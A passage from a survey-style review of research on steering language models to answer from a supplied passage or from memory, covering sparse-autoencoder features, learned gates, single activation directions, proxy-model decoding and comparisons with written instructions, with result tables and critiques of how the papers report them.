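A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, divides the model more finely than attention heads do. It rewrites the activations at one layer as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any input. For Llama 3 8B, it turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and many are interpretable, so changing a few should disturb the model less than adding a vector that mixes many concepts.

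In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) used these features in a method called SpARE. They gave each model questions with altered passages and sorted the questions by whether the model answered from the context or from memory. They then calculated each feature's mutual information with the source of the answer, which measures how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about which source the model used. It is zero for a feature that behaves identically in both groups.

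SpARE keeps the features with the highest mutual information and assigns each to the source for which it is more active on average. In Gemma 2 9B, it selected less than 0.05% of the features in the six layers it edited.

SpARE favours the context by reducing the memory features and raising the context features. If a memory feature has a value of 3 and averages 2 when the model answers from memory, SpARE subtracts 2. If a context feature has a value of 1 and averages 4 when the model answers from the context, SpARE adds 3. If the context feature is already at 5, SpARE adds nothing. The autoencoder converts these changes into a vector, which SpARE multiplies by a steering strength and adds at the last token of the prompt. SpARE therefore makes a different change for each prompt, unlike ContextFocus. It favours memory by reversing the roles of the two groups.

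The closest Zhao and colleagues came to testing an instruction to use the context was a prompt with worked examples that answer from altered passages, like the counterfactual demonstrations of Zhou and colleagues. The other methods also used worked examples, but with true passages that agreed with the model's memory. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the context on NQ-Swap and Macnoise, two sets of questions with altered passages.

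| Model | Dataset | No method | Counterfactual examples | Contrastive decoding | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap | 42.7 | 73.4 | 65.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | NQ-Swap | 41.7 | 63.3 | 54.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | NQ-Swap | 46.0 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Macnoise | 69.4 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 92.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Macnoise | 62.4 | 47.5 | 70.1 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Macnoise | 59.3 | 47.2 | 64.1 | 88.0 |

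On NQ-Swap, the worked examples produced most of the gain that SpARE did, falling only four to six points short. On Macnoise, they made the models less faithful, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain why. Combining an instruction with worked examples might have done better than either alone, as it did for Zhou and colleagues, but this comparison can't show that.

SpARE also made the models answer from memory more often, raising the rate on NQ-Swap from 22–27% to 44–48%. Prompting with worked examples whose answers did not come from their passages gave rates of 44% on Llama 3 and 43% on Gemma, but only 32% on Llama 2.

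SpARE needed about 128 examples to work well. The autoencoder is the more demanding requirement. Public ones exist for some models, but Zhao and colleagues had to train their own for Llama 2, which took about 300 hours on an A100 graphics processor for each layer.

### Choosing fewer features

SpARE can select more than 50 features in a layer. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that changing just one of these features sometimes corrected more answers than changing them all. They think a feature's high correlation with faithful answers can be misleading, because an influential feature may activate others that have little effect of their own, and the correlation does not distinguish between them.

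The key-path identification method raises each of the ten best candidate features in a layer separately and records which five features in each affected layer increase most. It represents each of these effects as an arrow in a graph. The method treats a feature with many incoming arrows as a key feature, because many other features activate it. It then tests the key features individually, finds the layer with the most effective one, and changes the key features in that layer and earlier layers. In total, it changes between 8 and 15 features in the whole model.

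Zhang and colleagues tested only questions that a model had already answered from memory despite seeing an altered passage, so scores without steering are close to zero. The table gives the percentage of these questions for which the model gave the passage's answer under each method.

| Model | Dataset | Counterfactual examples | SpARE | Key paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap | 22.8 | 68.8 | 72.8 |
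| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Swap | 16.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | NQ-Swap | 13.7 | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Macnoise | 9.8 | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Macnoise | 15.5 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Macnoise | 7.5 | 43.0 | 75.8 |

They report an average relative improvement of 18% over SpARE, or about 10 percentage points. More than half of that gain comes from Gemma on Macnoise, and the average gain in the other five comparisons is 5.6 points. They attribute SpARE's low score on Gemma to a poor choice of layers.

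The worked examples did far worse here than in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, at least partly because this test excludes every question that the model already answered from the passage. Neither study's baselines include an instruction to use the context.

The clearer advantage of key-path identification is that it does less damage on questions without a conflict. The models scored 99–100% on these questions unsteered. SpARE lowered accuracy to between 77% and 95%, while key-path identification kept it at 95% or higher. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, key-path identification lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 38% to 33% with the features chosen on NQ-Swap, about the same drop as with SpARE.

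Zhang and colleagues also applied both methods to the counterfactual part of FaithEval, a benchmark of context faithfulness. Its passages are written to support a false answer throughout, which makes them more complex than passages with one entity replaced. The researchers tested every question and kept the features selected on the simpler datasets. All figures are percentages.

| Model | No steering | SpARE, from NQ-Swap | SpARE, from Macnoise | Key paths, from NQ-Swap | Key paths, from Macnoise |
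|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.7 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 58.1 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.0 | 50.6 | 60.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 |

On FaithEval, key-path identification gained between 6 and 13 points, while SpARE lost about 30 points or more on both Llama models. So a method that does well on entity substitution can fail badly on other kinds of passages. Zhang and colleagues did not test a prompt or worked examples on FaithEval, so it is unclear whether an instruction could have matched the gain.

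Researchers still disagree about how to choose and change features. Zhao and colleagues found that SpARE performed worse than no steering when it only added features. Key-path identification also only adds features, yet it outperformed the full version of SpARE. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores works poorly, but its remedy is to add features similar to the selected ones. Its experiments used other generation tasks, so the two remedies may suit different problems.

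Building the graph for Gemma took 3.9 hours on one A100. The method also needs autoencoders for consecutive layers, and Zhang and colleagues found no satisfactory set for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Learning when to intervene

Anand and colleagues found that the best steering strength varies between inputs, which is a problem for any method with a fixed setting, such as *ParamMute*. *ParamMute* suppresses the feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers that are unusually active when a model contradicts the passage it was given, so that the model relies less on memory.

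Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, replace this kind of edit with gates, which are learned multipliers that depend on the input. In outline:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + output of the attention heads + gate × output of the feed-forward block

Gate values vary by prompt, with low values reducing the contribution of memory and higher values preserving it. The model's weights stay fixed, and the gates add trainable parameters equal to only 0.01% of the model's size, or about 800,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters. A revised version of the paper, now titled *SPARK*, reports more faithful answers than competing methods on six datasets and argues that leaving the original weights unchanged preserves the model's general abilities.

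In principle, gates could also leave the model unchanged when a passage is irrelevant, a case in which fixed vectors did harm in Goyal and Daumé's experiments. But the training rewards faithfulness to the context, so whether the gates learn this probably depends on whether the training examples include irrelevant passages.

The gates need more preparation than a steering vector. An operator has to collect training questions and run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score best. The published code can run this training on a single GPU, but a different model would need its own gates. An operator can reuse a written instruction on another model without training, although its effect may change.

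## One direction that trades memory for context

Sparse features and learned gates adjust many parts of a model at once. Minder and colleagues looked for a simpler control, a single number inside the model that determines whether it answers from the context or from memory. They call this number a knob because an operator could turn it towards either source without writing an instruction.

### Finding the knob

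The researchers first needed a model that could follow either the context or its own memory on request. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a false passage, a question and one of two instructions: "Only consider the context in answering the query" or "Ignore the context in answering the query". One passage says Bamako is the capital of Lima, so the right answer is Lima with the first instruction and Mali with the second. They measured pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right with both instructions, so a model that always follows the passage scores zero.

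They fine-tuned the model on 2,048 such examples. Then they ran it on the same passage and question with each instruction, and copied the attention heads' outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The context's answer became likely only after layer 24, so the earlier layers probably encode which source to use rather than the answer itself.

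At layer 16, Minder and colleagues searched for a direction u, a vector of length 1, that carries this choice. They took the part of the activation that lies along u in one run and put it into the other run, and adjusted u until this swap alone changed the answer. Finally, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the activation's value along u to a fixed number c:

new activation = old activation + (c − u · old activation) × u

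Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (5, 10). Its value along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. To set this to 6, the method subtracts 5 × u, or (3, 4), which leaves (2, 6). Unlike a steering vector, which adds the same amount to every activation, this method gives every activation the same value along u. For Llama, that value is set to 6 to get answers from the context and to −6 to get answers from memory.

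In the fine-tuned model, the knob reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction. In the ordinary instruct version of Llama, which had no training on the task, it reached 73%, well above the instruction's score. In the base model it scored 0% without worked examples, but with ten of them it did better than the instruction. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but the settings differ greatly between models. The settings for Gemma are 150 for context and −100 for memory, and in Mistral the signs are reversed.

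The result for the untuned model is weaker evidence about context faithfulness than it looks, because pair accuracy combines following the passage with ignoring it. Jeripity Venkata's experiments with Llama 4 and DeepSeek showed that ignoring a passage is often harder, so much of the knob's lead may come from the cases where the model had to ignore it. The comparison also used only one wording of each instruction; a later section covers a test of the knob against ten wordings. Minder and colleagues report that the models did better when they could copy the answer from the context than when they had to calculate with a fact from it.

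### A direction from paired prompts

Lou and colleagues obtained a direction without training it or fine-tuning a model. For each question, they wrote one prompt with the question alone and one with a conflicting passage before it. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly without the passage, both as written and in four paraphrases, but answered from the passage when it was present.

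For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token over each set of prompts and calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

This is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They chose the layer with the lowest similarity, where the passage had turned the activations furthest, leaving out the final layer. This was layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and 21 in Qwen3 8B. The direction is the difference between the averages at that layer:

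v = average without the passage − average with the passage

Adding the vector with a positive strength makes the model favour its memory, and a negative strength makes it favour the context. Lou and colleagues add it only at the last token of the prompt. The vector uses the same contrast as the context-only vector that Anand and colleagues tested, except for its sign and the choice of questions. That context-only vector did worse than their combined vector.

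Much of the direction probably reflects the presence of any text before the question. Lou and colleagues also computed vectors from passages that agreed with the model's memory and from passages belonging to other questions. These two vectors and the one from conflicting passages had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90. But the conflict still made a difference on ParaConflict, a set of questions with false passages. The vector from conflicting passages raised the share of answers that followed the context from 81.7% to 96.5%, while the other two raised it only to 84.4% and 83.2%.

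Intermediate strengths do not produce a careful balance of the two sources. When Llama was asked how many episodes the fourth season of *The Flash* has and given a passage that put the number at 360, it first answered 23. With moderate steering it said that the number should be 23, not 360, and with stronger steering it answered 360. The smooth curves that Lou and colleagues report are averages over many questions, and some individual answers never changed. Llama still placed the George V Coast in Africa, as the passage did, even at a strength of 3 towards memory, which should have produced Antarctica.

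### The comparison with other internal methods

Lou and colleagues compared their direction with several earlier methods on NQ-Swap and Macnoise, including CK-PLUG, which adjusts token probabilities during decoding, and CSKS, which uses two small auxiliary models. They counted a response as following the context only if it contained the passage's answer and not the memorized one. The table gives the percentage of such responses.

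| Method | Llama: NQ-Swap | Llama: Macnoise | Qwen: NQ-Swap | Qwen: Macnoise | Gemma: NQ-Swap | Gemma: Macnoise | Mistral: NQ-Swap | Mistral: Macnoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 49.4 | 27.3 | 36.7 | 22.2 | 52.6 | 25.4 | 45.8 | 23.8 |
| ContextFocus | 56.8 | 31.5 | 42.3 | 25.7 | 58.1 | 29.3 | 51.2 | 27.1 |
| Knob | 52.3 | 30.1 | 46.1 | 27.4 | 60.7 | 32.5 | 54.6 | 28.6 |
| CSKS | 57.2 | 32.2 | 49.7 | 30.1 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 56.8 | 29.7 |
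| CK-PLUG | 53.4 | 30.9 | 55.2 | 29.5 | 64.3 | 37.7 | 57.7 | 30.2 |
| PH3 | 52.4 | 28.9 | 51.5 | 28.5 | 54.3 | 32.4 | 49.1 | 25.7 |
| JuICE | 54.5 | 34.0 | 48.4 | 34.2 | 66.9 | 38.5 | 58.3 | 30.4 |
| SpARE | 52.7 | 30.9 | 54.4 | 34.3 | 68.3 | 42.4 | 55.9 | 29.2 |
| Lou's direction | 55.5 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 65.4 | 40.6 | 60.2 | 31.1 |

The new direction scored highest in four of the eight columns and averaged 47.1%, one point above SpARE. On Llama with NQ-Swap, the gain was six points, from 49.4% to 55.5%. Lou and colleagues print 55.5% in bold as the best result in that column, but ContextFocus and CSKS both scored higher.

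The direction was better at making models ignore the passage than use it. On NQ-Swap, steering towards memory raised memory answers by an average of 24 points across the four models, while steering towards the context raised context answers by 13. Llama's memory answers rose from 33.7% to 56.8%, and Gemma's from 32.8% to 80.9%. Only Qwen gained more when steered towards the context.

Small changes in how the vector was applied shifted the scores by more than most of the gaps between methods. When Lou and colleagues applied it between the attention heads and the feed-forward block instead of after the layer, the share of context answers on NQ-Swap rose to 59.7% for Llama and 71.1% for Mistral, but fell to 51.1% for Qwen and 53.2% for Gemma. Several earlier methods, including ContextFocus, also gained less in this comparison than in their own papers. The ranking therefore does not reliably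 show which method would do best after careful tuning.

A larger gap is that none of the prompts tells the model to use the passage. They contain only the passage, the question and the word "Answer:", so the results can't show whether any of these methods works better than adding a one-sentence instruction.

### An instruction against two small models

The original tests of CSKS do include an instruction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, fine-tuned one small model to follow the context and another to keep to its memory. While a large model writes, CSKS adds the difference between their scores for each possible next token:

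new score = large model's score + α × (context-following model's score − memory-following model's score)

Suppose the large model scores "Musk" at 2 and "Dorsey" at 3. The context-following model scores them at 4 and 1, and the memory-following model at 1 and 3. With α at 1, "Musk" gets 2 + (4 − 1) = 5 and "Dorsey" gets 3 + (1 − 3) = 1, so the large model's answer changes from "Dorsey" to "Musk". CSKS doesn't alter activations, so it can work through a commercial service that provides token probabilities. Wang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo using only the five most probable tokens at each step.

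They tested larger models than most steering studies do, using questions that offered both the passage's answer and the original one. They scored accuracy from 0 to 100, giving more weight to harder questions, such as those with absurd false claims or famous subjects.

| Model | Question set | No method | Instruction | Contrastive decoding | CSKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | MuSiQue | 38.1 | 53.1 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
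| Llama 3 70B | PopQA | 34.3 | 57.1 | 32.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MuSiQue | 42.6 | 52.3 | 67.7 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | PopQA | 43.6 | 54.6 | 67.8 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | MuSiQue | 59.0 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | PopQA | 64.5 | 76.3 | 75.4 | 80.5 |

The instruction raised the score by 8 to 23 points without any training. CSKS beat the instruction in every row, by anywhere from 4 to 38 points. Wang and colleagues didn't test the two together, although combinations did best in many of the experiments with PH3 and ContextFocus.

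Stronger settings of CSKS reduced other abilities. At an α of 2, Qwen's accuracy on a sample of MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 86.5% to 83.1%. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 54.5% to 46.6%.

### More evidence in the prompt

Lou and colleagues also varied what they call the strength of external knowledge, which mattered more than steering. These are the context-answer rates for Llama 3.1 8B on NQ-Swap.

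| Context | Unsteered | Steered towards context | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 54.2 | 58.1 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 1.3 |

The paper doesn't define what the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 count. The first row matches its main results, so 1 must be the ordinary condition with one passage. The others could count different passages that support the same answer or copies of one passage. In either case, adding to the context raised the unsteered rate by 24 points, about four times the gain from steering with one passage. Steering then added little more.

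This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that repeating a passage makes models follow it more. It also suggests that extra support for a trusted document can be more effective than altering activations.

### Responses that went missing

Lou and colleagues' main claim is that the direction is general. They applied the vector and strengths they had chosen on NQ-Swap to four other datasets. In their main results for Llama, context answers rose from 27.0% to 34.1% on Macnoise, from 81.4% to 90.8% on ParaConflict, from 60.0% to 60.7% on CounterFact and from 30.0% to 53.3% on MemoTrap, which asks for unfamiliar endings to familiar phrases. Vectors built from one kind of fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, also shifted answers about others, such as a person's religion.

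Such percentages can mislead when steering reduces the number of valid responses, as it did in a separate analysis of steering strength. The steered rates there are higher than in the main results, but they must be shares of the valid responses, because some would otherwise imply more context answers than valid responses. The last column multiplies each rate by the number of valid responses to give the approximate number of context answers.

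| Dataset | Valid responses, unsteered → steered | Context-answer rate (%) | Number of context answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 1,711 → 1,292 | 81.8 → 98.8 | 1,400 → 1,276 |
| Macnoise | 1,047 → 706 | 27.3 → 43.8 | 286 → 309 |
| MemoTrap | 624 → 571 | 30.1 → 58.0 | 188 → 331 |
| CounterFact | 2,160 → 2,005 | 60.8 → 63.0 | 1,313 → 1,263 |

On ParaConflict, the rate rose by 17 points while the number of context answers fell by more than 100. Steering also reduced the number of context answers on CounterFact, and the gain on Macnoise almost disappeared. Only MemoTrap had a large increase. Invalid responses are presumably ones that steering made unusable. Their number can jump, as it did on Macnoise, where raising the strength from 1.4 to 1.6 cut the valid responses from 706 to 147.

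Steering also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict to resolve. Lou and colleagues steered Llama on questions it already answered correctly, without giving it a conflicting passage. Steering towards the context lowered accuracy from 100% to 85.5% on ParaConflict, 86.7% on Macnoise, 91.1% on MemoTrap and 91.7% on CounterFact. Steering towards memory lowered it to 98.0%, 80.8%, 84.2% and 88.8%, in the same order. A model that already answers correctly from memory should lose nothing when steered towards memory, so part of this loss is probably general damage. An operator can switch steering off when there is no passage, but will often not know in advance whether a passage conflicts with what the model remembers.

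### Retrieval, long conversations and rules

Lou and colleagues next applied the NQ-Swap direction to tasks with context other than short false passages. Prompts in RGB and CRAG include retrieved documents. Questions in LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval are about earlier conversations, and prompts in IFEval and FollowBench include rules for the form of the response. The table shows each benchmark's own score without and with steering.

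| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
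| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
| FollowBench | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

Every score rose, but the largest gain for both Llama and Gemma was on RGB, the task most like the one that produced the vector. RGB has only 100 questions, its passages contain deliberate falsehoods, and an answer counts as correct if it repeats the falsehood. In one success, a model changed its answer for the winner of the 2017 French presidential election from Emmanuel Macron to Marine Le Pen. On CRAG, whose web passages resemble what a search engine returns, the average gain was less than two points. On IFEval, Llama's gain of 1.4 points amounts to seven more prompts out of 500.

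The sign of the steering strength is also inconsistent, and the inconsistency is not explained. Lou and colleagues define negative strengths as favouring the context, but all their examples from these tasks, including the French election, used positive strengths, which should favour memory. They may have reversed the sign for these experiments. If they didn't, the gains came from steering the models towards memory, and would not support the claim that one preference for supplied information underlies all the tasks.

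### Functions that no longer exist

Most of Lou and colleagues' datasets involve short factual answers. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested steering on programming in *That's Deprecated!*. In programming, context often has to override memory because software libraries change. They asked Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to solve Python problems, and noted which functions and operators each solution used. They then falsely told the model that one of these no longer existed, or that a new function had replaced it, and asked again. All three models mostly kept using the old code.

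To build a steering vector, Bae and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations which source a response would follow. They averaged the difference between activations with and without the conflicting statement and kept only the part along the classifier's direction. The table gives the percentage of responses that switched to the new information after steering, out of those that had not used it before.

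| Task | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 2.4 | 23.7 | 1.0 |
| Olympic winners | – | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 16.3 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 23.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Programming, using the classifier from factual questions | 2.3 | 1.2 | 9.2 |

The vector changed fewer than a quarter of the responses in every case, and success did not rise steadily with model size. Bae and colleagues report a 12.6% improvement over a random baseline in their abstract, but in their results 12.6% is the 8B model's success rate in the last row, when both directions of steering are combined.

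The classifiers give more direct evidence about a shared direction. Classifiers trained on factual questions were about 50% accurate on code at most layers, no better than guessing, but accuracy peaked at 80.65% in the 8B model. Bae and colleagues conclude that smaller models mostly encode the conflict differently in each domain and that a more general representation starts to appear in larger models.

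This is evidence against a universal direction, but not strong evidence against steering on code. The experiment used only one steering strength and the layer where the classifier was most accurate, which may not be the best layer for steering. Some of the models' resistance was also reasonable, since Python is unlikely to remove a basic operator. Directions for words of authority, discussed in a later section, also failed to transfer.

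### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction can also change its meaning within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find a direction that separates true from false answers in the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They then gave the model a conversation in which a chatbot came to describe itself as conscious. By the end, the classifier's labels for answers about the model's consciousness had reversed, with claims of conscious experience marked as true and denials as false. Its labels for answers to basic science questions mostly stayed the same.

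Replaying a script from another model had a similar effect, so the model didn't need to have written the conversation itself. Science fiction stories that were clearly fictional caused much less change. In a scripted argument between two chatbots, the direction switched back and forth as the model took each side. The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4B version, so experiments on small models could miss it.

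Lampinen and colleagues also added a direction to the activations before the model answered. The same intervention sometimes had opposite effects on the answer at different points in a conversation. They studied factuality rather than the choice between context and memory, so this does not show that the effect of Lou's direction would reverse.

The conversation tasks in Lou and colleagues' experiments do not rule this out either. They placed each conversation history inside a single user message, so the model read a transcript instead of continuing a conversation as a participant. Chatbot operators would need to test the vector late in real conversations, especially ones in which the model has already given an answer.

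### When a vector is likely to be unreliable

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined why a steering vector can work well on average but still fail on many prompts. He tested the method of Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2 7B with 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, none of which concerned the use of context.

One predictor of steering success was how closely the differences from individual prompt pairs aligned with their average. For example, differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. Differences of (2, 4) and (2, −4) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.45 with it. Both sets produce the same steering vector, but Braun's results suggest that steering will be less reliable for the behaviour behind the second set.

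Steering was also more reliable when the activations for positive and negative examples overlapped less along the vector. Braun attributes failures to behaviours that a single direction describes poorly. Both checks require only the activations used to build the vector, so an operator could run them before generating any steered text.

Lou and colleagues report the similarity between their two average activations. This similarity can be low even when individual questions point in many directions, so it can't show how well the vector represents each question.

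Braun also compared vectors built from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. If the same is true of vectors that steer a model between context and memory, a vector that works well is not evidence that the model has only one direction for that choice. Several directions could produce much the same shift, which would fit the similar scores of many methods in Lou and colleagues' comparison.

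## Ten instructions and a steering vector on passages the model rejects

Minder and colleagues compared steering with a single wording of the instruction, and Lou and colleagues compared it with no instruction. Ho and colleagues tested a steering vector against ten instructions on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using only passages that the models had already rejected.

### Selecting the passages

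The passages came from two datasets. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) built BaseFakepedia in *A Glitch in the Matrix?* by having a language model write paragraphs that assert a false fact throughout. One places Paris in the heart of Asia and praises the city's Asian traditions. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) built CUB NQ for *CUB*, a benchmark covered in the next section, by replacing an entity in Natural Questions passages with a false one. The rest of each passage still describes the true entity. One passage attributes the alpha, beta and gamma efferent neurons to the autonomic nervous system, although they belong to the somatic nervous system.

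Ho and colleagues kept a passage for a model only if the model did not give the passage's answer either before or after reading it. They then removed defective passages, such as ones that never state the false fact. This left 248 BaseFakepedia and 152 CUB NQ passages for Llama, 254 and 56 for Mistral, and 180 and 129 for Gemma.

They measure the flip rate, the share of these passages on which a method makes the model give the passage's answer. This is the context-answer rate on questions where that rate would be zero without the method.

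Flip rates are therefore lower than an operator would see on unselected passages. Before the selection, the BaseFakepedia passage alone changed the answer in 46% of cases for Llama, 54% for Mistral and 42% for Gemma. If an instruction flips 96% of Llama's remaining answers and leaves the already changed ones as they are, Llama follows about 98% of all passages. With a flip rate of 55%, it would follow about 76%. The two instructions differ by 41 points on the selected passages but only by about 22 on all passages.

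The selection also makes it unsafe to compare models, because each has its own set of passages. Mistral accepted the most passages without help, so the ones it rejected may be unusually hard to accept. Some rejections were reasonable. In 79 of 1,033 cases, the passage named the true entity alongside the false one, for example by describing a product as a collaboration between Boeing and Ferrari.

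### Scoring whole answers

A model sometimes gives the passage's answer and then says it is wrong. Gemma once completed a sentence to say that Yerevan is the capital of Munich, then added that this is incorrect in reality. A program that checks only the first words would count this as a success. Minder and colleagues used such a check, which is sound for one-word answers but can be unreliable for longer ones. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that scoring multiple-choice questions by the first token badly misrepresented what instruction-tuned models went on to write.

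Ho and colleagues instead had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read each answer in full. An answer counts as a flip if it asserts the false fact or attributes it to the document (as in "The document states that…"), without denying it or giving the true fact instead. An answer that gives the true fact but makes a small concession to the passage does not count. For example, one model invented a luxury "Bentley iPad" made by Bentley Motors, but maintained that Apple makes the standard iPad.

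### The ten instructions

Each instruction came directly after the passage and before the question. Three simply asked the model to answer based on the context, to use only the context, or to act as a document question-answering system. Three stricter ones told it to follow the context even if it was false, to assume everything in it was true, or to ignore what it knew and treat the context as the only source of truth.

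The other four instructions gave the model a reason to set the truth aside by presenting the passage as fiction, as a test with made-up facts, as an accurate description of a world in which the model was role-playing, or as a hypothesis. Ho and colleagues borrowed this approach from research on jailbreaking, which tries to get models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. Like the opinion templates of Zhou and colleagues, these wordings let a model give the passage's answer without claiming that it is true, but none of the ten instructions asked for a person's opinion.

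On BaseFakepedia, flip rates ranged from 55.2% to 96.0% for Llama, 40.2% to 68.9% for Mistral and 66.1% to 99.4% for Gemma, depending on the instruction. The instructions also ranked differently across models. "Answer the question based on the context", perhaps the most obvious wording, ranked fifth for Llama and last for Gemma. An operator who changes models therefore needs to test the wording again.

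These ranges seem to conflict with *Flaw or Artifact?*, in which Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from poor scoring. They tested the same Llama and Gemma models with 12 prompt templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Gemma's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when they scored it by the probabilities it gave the answer options, but about half a point when another language model judged its answers.

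The scoring method can't explain the spread that Ho and colleagues found, because they also had a language model read the answers. A better explanation is that the two experiments varied different things. Hua and colleagues paraphrased one request, and their questions did not set a passage against the model's memory. The ten instructions ask for different things, and the selected passages are ones the model does not readily follow. A model can respond consistently to paraphrases of one request and still respond very differently to "use the context" and "this is fiction".

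### Asking for one word

All ten instructions ended by telling the model to answer with one word only, but Ho and colleagues also ran them without this limit. On the passage that places Paris in Asia, three instructions made Mistral answer "Asia" with the one-word limit: the order to follow the context even if false, the order to ignore its knowledge, and the fiction frame. Without the limit, only the first still worked. When told to assume that everything in the context was true, Mistral replied that Paris is not in Asia.

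Ho and colleagues report that the one-word request adds 4 to 12 points, depending on the model. But their figures for Gemma show a gain of about 19 points, from 80.6% without the request to 99.4% with it. They also report a rise from 88.5% to 96.1% for Mistral, although no instruction exceeded 68.9% on that model in their main results. The 88.5% and 96.1% may belong to Llama, whose best instruction reached 96.0%.

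Without an instruction, models often begin with an objection such as "I'm afraid that's a mistake". Where the best instruction worked, it raised by 0.72 to 0.94 the probability that the response would begin with the first token of the passage's answer, so the model didn't object first. When the model could write freely, that token typically appeared only around the 22nd position, which left room for an objection before it.

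The one-word request may therefore hide the model's disagreement without removing it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that a model's internal belief influences whether it retracts a wrong answer, and that it fails to retract one it believes is correct. A retraction like Gemma's is thus a sign that the model still treats the passage's claim as false. If the passage is wrong, a user who gets only a one-word answer loses a useful warning. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, likewise found that most models spread more misinformation when told to be concise.

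### Instructions, decoding and steering

Ho and colleagues tested the knob with the vectors and strengths that Minder and colleagues published. They also tested context-aware decoding, a form of contrastive decoding that *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The table gives flip rates in per cent. "Knob prompt" is the text that Minder and colleagues used, without the vector.

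| Method | BaseFakepedia: Llama | BaseFakepedia: Mistral | BaseFakepedia: Gemma | CUB NQ: Llama | CUB NQ: Mistral | CUB NQ: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst instruction | 55.2 | 40.2 | 66.1 | 16.4 | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| Best instruction | 96.0 | 68.9 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 11.7 | 18.5 | 5.0 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| Knob prompt | 87.1 | 51.6 | 90.0 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 36.4 |
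| Knob prompt and vector | 96.8 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 47.4 | 51.8 | 46.5 |

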